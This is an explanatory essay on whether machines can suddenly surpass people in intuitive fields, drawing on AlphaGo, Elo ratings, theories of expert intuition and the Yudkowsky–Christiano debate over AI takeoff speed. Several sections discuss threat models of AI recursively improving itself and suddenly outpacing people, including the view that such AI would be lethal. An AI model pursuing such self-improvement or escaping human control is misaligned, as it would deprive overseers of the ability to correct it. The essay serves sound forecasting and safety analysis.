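# Whether machines can suddenly surpass people in fields thought to need human intuition

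## What "sudden" and "intuition" mean in this question

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of eighteen world titles. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Players had long described good judgement in Go as a matter of feel, and many experts had expected the best humans to stay ahead for years.

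The match raised the question of whether machines can suddenly surpass people in other fields that seem to need human intuition. Some writers took AlphaGo as a sign that they can. Others answer that the jump was smaller than it looked, or that a board game is a poor guide to work with no fixed rules and no final score. Part of the disagreement comes from the words. People use "sudden" to mean at least three different things, and two rival explanations of intuition lead to different expectations about machines.

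### Three things that "sudden" can mean

A result can be sudden because it breaks with the trend before it. Such a break is called a discontinuity and can be measured in years. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new result represents, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose the last known figure, from five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress, so after subtracting five, the discontinuity is 95 years. The group treats ten years as substantial and a hundred as large, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten clear cases of more than a century. Because the method subtracts the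 years that passed, a field that stands still for a hundred years and then makes up the lost ground all at once does not qualify.

Whether progress counts as sudden depends largely on what is measured. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts suggests measures such as cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, cotton cleaned per worker per day, cost, and injuries to workers. A jump in one measure doesn't imply a jump of the same size in the others.

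"Sudden" can also mean that machines pass people quickly, whether or not they break a trend. This depends on how long machines take to cross the human range, from matching beginners to beating the best human at a task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the range in chess at ratings from about 800 to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record, and the crossing at about 49 years. The end point is a little unclear because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts uses 2006, when a program's rating first passed the human record, since winning one match does not make a player stronger overall. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), the range in Go runs from 30 kyu for a beginner to at least the ninth professional dan, and the top ranks seem to lie closer together than the low ones,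 so counting ranks measures skill only roughly.

"Sudden" can also describe a forecasting surprise, a result that comes earlier than people expected. Such a surprise depends on the forecasts as much as on the machines, and it can happen even when the machines improve steadily.

How well people can prepare depends on the kind of suddenness. Those who plan by extrapolating past progress will miss a discontinuity. People may predict the date of a quick crossing and still have little time to adjust. A forecasting surprise may only mean that nobody extrapolated the trend.

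### Elo ratings, and three invented cases

The usual measure of strength in chess, and often in Go, is the Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player stands d points above another, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With d = 100, the term 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E = 1/1.56, or 0.64: the stronger player should take about 64 points from a hundred games. With d = 400 the term is 10^(−1) = 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, or 0.91. Two equal players get 0.5 each. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds, E/(1 − E), by ten.

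Steady improvement can therefore look sudden to people who only hear who won. Suppose a champion is rated 2800 and a program gains exactly 100 rating points every year. When the program is rated 2000, its expected score against the champion is 1%. Four years later it is 9%, four years after that 50%, and after another four 91%. The program's rating rises in a straight line, but its results go from mostly losses to mostly wins in the eight years between 9% and 91%.

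On a scale, one kind of suddenness can occur without the others. Suppose the human range runs from 800 to 2800.

- Programs enter the range in 1960 and gain 20 points a year, so that by 1990 they stand at 1400. In 1991 a new program reaches 1820, just as its builders had promised and everyone expected. That is 21 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 20 years. Progress then drops back to 20 points a year, and programs reach 2800 only in 2040, eighty years after they entered the range. Nobody would call that a quick crossing.
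- Programs start far below any human beginner and gain 400 points every year. They go from 800 to 2800 in five years. No year stands out from the year before, and people who had plotted the earlier results knew the date in advance.
- Programs gain 40 points a year and take fifty years to cross. When they reach 2300, experts announce that the last 500 points require something no machine has, and predict another century. The line gives twelve and a half years, and the line is right. The only sudden thing here is the experts' change of mind.

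### Why Go seemed to need intuition

Deep Blue won mostly by tree search, which means looking ahead through sequences of possible moves and replies, far faster than any person could. Go is hard to play this way. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives two reasons: the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves.

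According to Silver and colleagues, chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, while Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Over a whole game, there are roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

Nobody can search either total, though, so size is only half of the explanation. A program for either game has to stop searching at some point and judge the position it has reached. In chess a crude judgement is easy to write down, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, one for a pawn, and corrections for things like the safety of the king. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it and sometimes on stones at the other side of the board. The statistician I. J. Good described the problem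 in *New Scientist* in 1965, in an article that the blog Isegoria quotes. He wrote that players make qualitative judgements, such as whether something is too close to the enemy or too far away. He thought programmers could write good strategy into a computer if someone could put these judgements in precise quantitative terms, but he saw hardly any progress in that direction. People in this debate use "intuition" to mean, more or less, judgement that a skilled person makes without being able to state the rules behind it.

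When Kasparov lost in May 1997, Go still seemed safe from computers. According to Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, the *New York Times* ran an article on Go two months later. In it, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. A computer beat humans at Go nineteen years after his prediction. A follow-up column by the same journalist, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, quotes a 2016 email from Hut: "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

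That forecast was off by about eighty years, but the size of the error doesn't show how quickly programs were improving. Hut described their level in 1997, which was low in the human range, and not their rate of progress. By 2015, well before Lee's match, the surprise had already shrunk because a common guess was about another decade.

Douglas Hofstadter made a different sort of mistake about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat anyone in the world. Programs that could do so might appear, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. He gave no date, but claimed that a machine could play chess that well only if it had the kind of mind that does other things too.

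The computer scientist Ernest Davis reread the passage after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis wrote that the machine had still thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction, because it could already beat almost anyone without being able to answer a question as simple as what checkmate is. But he also thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. That approach was no longer enough for Kasparov to win when they played again a year later.

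Hofstadter responded in 1996 by lowering his opinion of chess. He had believed that it required thought, and now concluded that one could bypass the thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He may well have been right about chess. But if a field stops counting as intuitive once a machine masters it, then by definition no machine can ever surpass people in an intuitive field. A fair test has to use the label people gave the field beforehand. By that standard, Go certainly counts as intuitive, and chess probably does.

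### What intuition is, and what follows for machines

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of AI research, held that no set of rules captures expert intuition. He argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see what a situation calls for without them, drawing on a body and a way of life in which some things matter more than others. If he was right, interviewing experts and programming their answers will produce a mediocre imitation of them. According to Dr. Dobb's, MAC HACK, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt and Donald Eastlake developed at MIT in the late 1960s, became notorious for beating Dreyfus. The loss was embarrassing for him, but it was a weak argument against his claim about masters because he was not one.

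Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a Nobel laureate in economics, saw much less mystery in intuition. He wrote in 1992 that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition": a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, adopts this definition and reviews the chess research behind it. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identify the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. William Chase and Simon estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Simon saw the implication for machines, and told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that there were "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to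 do.

Some of the best evidence for Simon comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care. Kahneman and Klein describe how these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of cues from their answers. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then taught the cues to new nurses. So at least part of an intuition that the nurses could not at first explain consisted of cues that someone else could write down. Dreyfus could still object that a list of cues is not the whole skill.

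The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If Dreyfus was right, programs that run on hand-written rules should stay below the best humans wherever judgement counts, and decades of weak Go programs fit that forecast. If Simon was right, a machine that stores and recognises enough patterns should play like a master. It may also cross the range of human ability quickly, because it can practise far more in a month than a person can in a lifetime. AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks trained on human moves and on games against itself, seems to support Simon. But nobody wrote down rules of good judgement for it, so a defender of Dreyfus can say that he was right about rules and that programmers succeeded once they stopped relying on them. Dreyfus also doubted that learning machines would generalise as people do without something like human needs and a human body, which a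 game on a fixed board hardly tests.

Neither man's theory settles which experts have real intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders and other experts who decide well under pressure, took up that question together. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which cues have a stable relationship to what happens next, and a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, and so does poker, because good bets still pay off on average despite luck. Picking individual stocks and making long-term political forecasts do not meet the first, and Kahneman and Klein warn that experts' confidence is no guide to their accuracy.

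"Machines surpass human intuition" can therefore describe two different events, one of which is not new. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein explain that the cues in these fields are weak and the formulas are often wrong too, but the formulas do better largely because they apply the cues more consistently than people do. They also expect machines to do better in highly predictable settings, where people make mistakes because their attention occasionally lapses.

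Go fits neither description. Expert players' intuition is real, and lapses of attention do not explain why Lee lost four games out of five. Kahneman and Klein thought that people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and feedback. AlphaGo's wins suggest that many of the valid cues in Go are not simple, and that strong players had missed some of them.

Their list of what an algorithm requires also helps explain why computers took so long to master Go. An algorithm needs, among other things, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and confidence that one has the right variables. Go always had a measurable criterion, winning, and players had recorded plenty of games. But nobody had a list of the right variables, a gap Good pointed to in 1965. A program that learns the variables itself doesn't need people to supply them.

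If this is right, machines may surpass people more easily in fields where human intuition deserves trust than in fields where the experts are mostly guessing, which partly reverses the popular view. Trustworthy intuition depends on regular cues and clear feedback, and a learning program needs them too. Kahneman and Klein wrote about people and did not draw this conclusion. It is also limited by how much experience a program can get. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but the nurses learned from one sick infant at a time, and nobody can generate more of that experience by running a computer.

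## The view that superiority can arrive suddenly

The best-known case for sudden superiority comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that AI could surpass people abruptly and with disastrous results. He debated this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions add up over decades. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, a scenario known in such debates as "foom".

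In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky thought supported his view. Unlike the original AlphaGo, it started from random play and used no human games. It used tree search to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, trained the network to predict those moves and the winner, and repeated the process with the improved network. After three days of self-play it was better than any person, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

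### Discarding human knowledge of Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky first describes Hanson's position as he remembers it. Hanson thought an AI's overall design matters less than its knowledge of each field and the special-purpose parts that many companies will build and sell to one another. Both accumulate slowly, so no single laboratory should be able to leap ahead in many fields at once.

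AlphaGo Zero started with none of the standard corner sequences, tactics and teaching that Go players had built up over centuries, and it played better than the versions that began with human games. Hanson's view implies that it should have played worse. Yudkowsky concludes that accumulated expertise does little to keep machines from surpassing people. He had told Hanson that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he felt that Go had proved him right. He also thought that AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need an industry of suppliers. If other companies couldn't copy it, he attributed that to Google's special chips, DeepMind's unusual skill at using published ideas, or both.

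Yudkowsky's 2008 case rested mostly on self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so becomes better at redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go by playing itself, but it never changed its learning procedure, which people had written. The lesson Yudkowsky drew in 2017 therefore doesn't depend on self-improvement. By his account, Go programs went in two years from nowhere near beating a professional to so far beyond people that their makers were losing interest, and this only required people to improve and simplify the design. An AI that could also redesign itself might advance even faster.

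He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". So Go surprised even the leading advocate of sudden progress. The result can still count in his favour, since a result that surprises both sides supports the side it surprised less, but he shouldn't get credit for predicting it.

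An obvious objection is that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise against itself without learning anything about the outside world. Yudkowsky raised this himself, and answered that people still needed centuries to learn to play Go well. But the program played millions of games in its three days of training, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast computers can practise than of how much they learn from each game.

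AlphaGo Zero also discarded only one kind of human knowledge, expertise in Go. Its builders still relied on decades of research into how to train neural networks, including a recent design for very deep ones that Yudkowsky mentions. But the program showed that expertise in a particular field can become unnecessary once somebody has a good general learning method and a way to practise. This seriously weakens the idea that every field will need to accumulate its own expert knowledge over a long time.

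### One missing idea

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had taken up the case for gradual progress. Christiano's starting point was that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, that a predecessor with "19 out of 20 critical insights" need not have 95% of its successor's intelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

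1. AlphaGo contained very little that was new, if one counts everything that went into it, down to the matrix arithmetic and the chips.
2. AlphaGo nevertheless broke the trend in Go performance.
3. So technology can advance in small steps while performance advances in a large one.

How suddenly a machine surpasses people depends on how the ideas behind it combine. Suppose it needs twenty ideas. If each contributes an equal share, a machine with nineteen performs at 95% of the final level. If each idea doubles performance, nineteen give only half. If the machine doesn't work at all until every idea is in place, nineteen give nothing. Yudkowsky thinks that important inventions are often of this last sort. He says the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than enlarging one that had been flying badly. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency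 with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

Christiano countered with inventions that improved gradually, including computers and ships. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because there are enough past inventions to support either side. Yudkowsky likes to cite nuclear weapons, which brought an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of mass. But according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), they did not obviously bring a jump in cost-effectiveness.

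Whether AlphaGo broke the trend is also disputable, because the size of the break depends on how one draws the earlier trend line. The writer Gwern, whose comments Alexander reprints, thinks that arguing over the line misses the point. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs judged a position mainly by playing out many random games from it. Gwern says that progress with this method had stalled, and that programs using it alone still could not approach the level of human champions in 2021. He sees a long trend as a series of S-shaped curves, one for each method, as it improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. In his view, the trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time.

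If Gwern is right, a smooth trend doesn't show that ideas were unimportant. But the same point also weakens Yudkowsky's argument a little. If new methods usually arrive soon enough to keep the trend smooth, a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing what the next idea will be. Alexander made much the same point when he replied that Christiano's claim about gradual progress still stood.

The evidence is also incomplete, because the public saw only the versions of AlphaGo that DeepMind chose to show. Issawiki raises the question of how many designs the company tried first and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind had discarded a series of steadily improving programs, the jump in ability would look sudden partly because the company kept them secret. Yudkowsky's case would be much stronger if the last design turned out to be far better than the one before it.

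The argument shows that small technical steps can produce a large jump in performance, but not how often they do. Gradual research therefore doesn't guarantee gradual results, though it may well produce them most of the time.

### Apes and people

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The two species still have similar brains, but only people have built nuclear reactors and gone to the moon. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a mind can enormously increase what it achieves. Since such a change arose through evolution, he argues, AI developers may find one too.

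Alexander writes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to people each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet the first was rather dull and the second let a single species take over the world. He also compares the timescales of evolution and AI research. The second step took seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when evolution produced many of the main groups of animals. The same share of the 67 years between the start of AI research and his article is a little under one year. If AI research moved through the same stages at the same relative pace, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. Alexander admits that this comparison is very forced.

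AI Impacts discussed the ape comparison in its 2018 review of whether to expect a discontinuity around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad intellectual abilities of a person. Its main answer is that evolution was not selecting for the things people now excel at, such as physics and engineering. Natural selection favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard early humans may not have been dramatically better than the apes before them. The group adds that if evolution had selected for human-style success all along, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have been like people but somewhat less capable. It also suspects that much of our success comes from groups sharing inventions, for instance through language, rather than from individual brains.

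Christiano gave a similar answer in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander quotes. Developers want AI to be useful, so if a simple change would make it much more useful, they should make that change early. Alexander illustrates this with a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because management had ignored sales for years.

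Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the essay. In his 2021 reply, he pointed out that nobody selected people for building nuclear plants either. The brain that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals was general enough to do it, so some designs must be able to handle many new fields at once. He conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability. Alexander came away thinking that the ape comparison deserves little weight.

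Some people draw a narrower lesson from the apes, that bigger brains bring disproportionate gains and that more computing power will do the same for AI. AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a discontinuity. If buying more hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI approached human level.

These answers remove most but not all of the argument's force as a forecast. A modest change to a brain has enormously widened its abilities at least once, so such a change is possible. The claim that developers aim directly at useful abilities also only partly fits language models. Their basic training consists of predicting text, and skills such as programming are partly a by-product. Gwern notes that nobody at OpenAI could have said in 2015 at what size such models would start to do interesting things. To that extent, developers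 somewhat resemble evolution, since improving a model at one task also gives it other abilities.

### A few simple methods

Another argument starts from the possibility that intelligence is simple. A simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps only one. If it is also extremely valuable, each step should bring a large gain. So if general problem-solving rests on a few simple methods, finding the last of them could greatly improve machines all at once.

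AI Impacts lists some reasons people hold this view. Evolution found intelligence relatively quickly. Many other intellectual tasks may require little more than the mental moves a person needs for Go, plus some way of navigating a much larger number of situations. Today's neural networks may already be the right method and need only adjustment and more hardware. This last reason supports sudden progress less than the others do, because if no idea is missing, the remaining gains would come largely from adding computing power, and people would normally expect those gains to be gradual.

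AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare. When it made this argument, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, though it verified more as its search went on. Suppose there have been 1,000 simple inventions and only twenty large discontinuities of any kind. Even if a simple invention caused every one of the twenty, only 2% of simple inventions would have caused one. Intelligence could be an exception if it is far simpler, relative to its value, than anything people have invented before, but AI Impacts says it would need a strong reason to believe that and knows of none.

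AI Impacts left its conclusion open to revision. The review considers AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi as well as Go by the same method, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether it was a discontinuity, or whether anyone had been working hard on playing several games with one system. If recent AI research had produced a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people were already trying to improve, the group would have raised its estimate of the chance of a discontinuity with AGI. The increase would have been larger than one extra case seems to justify, because the people who expect jumps might then be right for reasons they had not managed to explain.

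Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, revived the simple-method argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and cites the human brain as proof that one can exist. When someone finds it, he expects a much more powerful and efficient kind of AI to appear suddenly in an unprepared world. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is closer to the hands. Both show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for the next idea.

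Byrnes acknowledges that the vast majority of AI safety researchers think this scenario is either extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. Still, AI Impacts' base rate only makes a missing method improbable, and more data on technologies such as suitcases and ships will not settle whether the brain uses one.

### Thresholds on a smooth curve

Yudkowsky's recent version of the argument relies less on breaks in a trend. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, accepts that AI progress looks incremental by some measures. For example, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the organisation METR tracks, has followed a roughly exponential curve. The page argues that smooth progress in one quantity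 can still have abrupt consequences.

Yudkowsky illustrated this view in 2021 with a nuclear reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to some number of further neutrons. He compared an average of 0.999 with one of 1.001. After n rounds, the starting population has multiplied by the average raised to the power n. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 rounds about 45 are left at an average of 0.999, while there are about 22 billion at 1.001. The two averages differ by only 0.2%, and the physics is the same in both cases.

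Alexander found this hard to apply to AI. Neutrons disappear, so a reaction can die out, but he sees nothing comparable in an AI that keeps finding ways to improve itself. The important factor is then how long each improvement takes, which could change gradually. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely only on self-improvement. They suggest that current systems may lack something else, such as good long-term memory or the ability to go on learning, and that fixing it might make everything "click". They say nobody knows how far away any such threshold is. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research.

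That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare early, as they want people to do, but a weaker reason to expect a threshold. Alexander compares the situation to walking a thousand miles across gently sloping ground. There may be a cliff just out of sight, and there may have been a few along the way, but someone who predicts the biggest one yet within the next mile needs specific evidence.

The 2025 supplement also draws a more cautious lesson from AlphaGo than Yudkowsky did in 2021, when he said that it broke the trend. The supplement says that Lee Sedol's defeat shocked the world, even though researchers can now plot how the underlying methods had been improving all along. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their main warning doesn't depend on speed, because they think AI will be lethal once it surpasses people. In their view, the chance of a fast change mostly affects how soon governments need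 to act.

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues for sudden change without assuming a hidden threshold. It cites an observation by Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, that progress was steady but equivalence with people was sudden. Jones used to answer many questions from new colleagues. One December a language model was answering some of them, and six months later 80% of the questions had stopped coming to him. The post also uses chess as an example. According to the post, computers gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

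The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. A program has to gain about 760 points to go from an expected score of 10% to one of 90%, which takes fifteen years at 50 points a year. Ten years would raise its expected score only to about 66%. Fifteen years is still quick for a game that people had played for centuries.

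## The view that progress is gradual where many people are trying

Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), starts from the premise that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine first. If the better machine would be worth a fortune, the worse one should already be worth a good deal, and it will attract rivals and investors. By the time a machine does a valuable job as well as people do, other machines should have been doing it a little less well for some time.

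In a November 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano reduced this view to two claims. The first is that a giant jump would surprise him if many people were working on a problem and making slow, steady progress. The second is that many people will generally be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. He meant both as claims about what typically happens, so one exception wouldn't refute either.

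Invented numbers can illustrate the first claim. Suppose there are twenty easy ways to improve a program, and a lone hobbyist finds one a year. A company that assigns twenty engineers to the program might find the rest in a few months, and anyone who had been following the hobbyist would see a leap. If 500 engineers had been working on it all along, they would already have found the easy improvements, and another twenty would make little difference.

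Christiano thinks computer Go was in roughly the hobbyist's position. In a September 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on such forecasts, he said DeepMind could advance so far because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". Plenty of companies were investing in better software, but hardly any of that money went into Go. He granted that DeepMind's later programs had got years ahead of the trend.

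Christiano also expected developers to spend enormous sums on every technology that matters for powerful AI. He said this in a conversation with Yudkowsky a week earlier, after Yudkowsky had written a running response to the 2018 essay. He estimated that AI research was receiving around $10 billion a year and computer hardware research around $100 billion, and guessed that spending would reach trillions by the time things got really strange. On this forecast, a newcomer could no longer do what DeepMind had done in Go, because it would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions on research. One can accept his explanation of Go and still doubt his forecast for AI, because the forecast also requires the money to go to the right places.

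### Prototypes and industries

Yudkowsky's examples of sudden invention include the first aeroplane and Bitcoin. He suggested that he was thinking of AI as an innovation while Christiano was thinking of it as an industry, and Christiano agreed. Christiano thinks innovations rarely have a big impact at first, because they start small and become more like industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered to most people, and Christiano thinks this is a large part of why so few people had been working on one.

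In its 2018 review, AI Impacts says that discontinuities are rare, but it excludes the beginnings of new things, which happen constantly. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the group's method. The group also doubts that new technologies start high on measures that matter. The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, with no smaller generations before it, but width was not the purpose of flying. When a measure does matter, people have usually been improving it by other means already. Bitcoin, for instance, took cryptocurrency transactions from nothing to something, but presumably made no visible difference to the total volume of electronic payments.

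By the same reasoning, an AI that revolutionised the economy overnight would also cause a jump in something people had long worked on, such as turning resources into profit. The group admits that it may not have examined very broad measures like this properly.

The ease of copying software is only a weak reason to expect sudden change. Once somebody has built an AI system, running a huge number of copies takes little further effort. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. People can install it on millions of computers within days, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but somebody first has to build a program that is far better than the one it replaces.

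### How fast "gradual" can be

People in this debate call Christiano's scenario a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the scenario includes several years of very fast economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* defines it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four, it has to grow by an average of 19% a year, about six times as fast.

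*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* attributes the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research. Early systems such as Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, speed up the research a little. Later ones speed it up more, and systems close to human level do the vast majority of the work. Christiano told Yudkowsky about a similar process, in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and doubles it once more three months after that. If each step took half as long as the one before, the total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) would be only twelve months. AI Impacts agrees that such a feedback loop wouldn't strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it might feel like one. The group doubts that the loop would go so far, because positive feedback is common in the world and very rarely comes to dominate.

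Christiano also argues that AI should overtake human researchers when doubling the ability of AI systems still takes months, not later when AI can double its ability in ten seconds. Suppose that people working alone would take a year to achieve a doubling, and that AI's own contribution starts near zero and grows faster than theirs. AI overtakes people when the two contributions are equal, and at that point a doubling takes them about six months together. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that anyone could measure progress this way. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution.

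The two men also disagree about whether the economy would show what AI can do. Yudkowsky expects laws and slow institutions to stop early AI from doubling world output, however capable it is. Governments already forbid things that would make their countries richer, such as building more houses. Growth could then look ordinary until an AI is powerful enough to get around the obstacles. Christiano allows for something similar. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later start. Gradual improvement in AI would therefore change the world gradually only if people used it as it improved.

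He also does not think that gradual progress makes AI safe. He told Yudkowsky that the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend has almost nothing to do with the speed of the takeoff, though a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful.

### Spending up to a threshold

Even if technology improves smoothly, its value might not. A boat that can almost reach the next island is much less useful than one that can. AI Impacts answers this with an example about guns. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, that speed otherwise made little difference, and that existing guns reached only 100 metres per second. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times as much for a gun that passed the threshold, so they would profit from building one even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much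 to produce. Bullet speed would then jump from 100 to 500 metres per second, but customers would get only slightly better value for money, because they would pay almost a hundred times the old price for a gun a hundred times as useful.

Suppose the old gun has a price of 1 and a usefulness of 1, while the new one has a usefulness of 100. If the new gun first sells at 95, each unit of money buys 100/95, or about 1.05, units of usefulness. Value for money reaches 2 when the price has fallen to 50, and 10 when it has fallen to 10. Crossing the threshold does lead to the large improvement expected, but only as fast as production gets cheaper.

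AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also relies on manufacturers knowing about the threshold. If nobody noticed how useful fast guns were until they cost only 10 to make, value for money could jump tenfold at once. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about thresholds of this sort when they say that nobody knows how far away the next one is. The argument works best for valuable goals that everyone can see, such as a self-driving car, and gives little reason to rule out a surprise.

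The review also considers whether machines might suddenly become much more valuable when they go from slightly worse than people to slightly better, because so much of the economy consists of human work. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, so a machine passes them one after another. Even compared with one person, it will be better at some tasks and worse at others. The two can divide the work unless an employer has to choose between hiring the person and buying the machine. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

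### Thirty-eight trends in past technology

AI Impacts studied how often technology advances in sudden jumps. The researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions, including some prompted by a bounty they offered in 2015. For each example they looked for measures with historical data, decided what the earlier trend was, and calculated how many years ahead of it each new result came. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new result to stand out from any plausible continuation.

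How far ahead of its time a technology appears depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits that growth.

The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and twelve had one that was both robust and larger than a hundred years. Ten events caused all of these large, robust discontinuities. Some events count in more than one trend. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, set records for carrying passengers and for the speed at which a country could deliver weapons. On average, about 14% of the total progress in a trend came from large, robust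 discontinuities.

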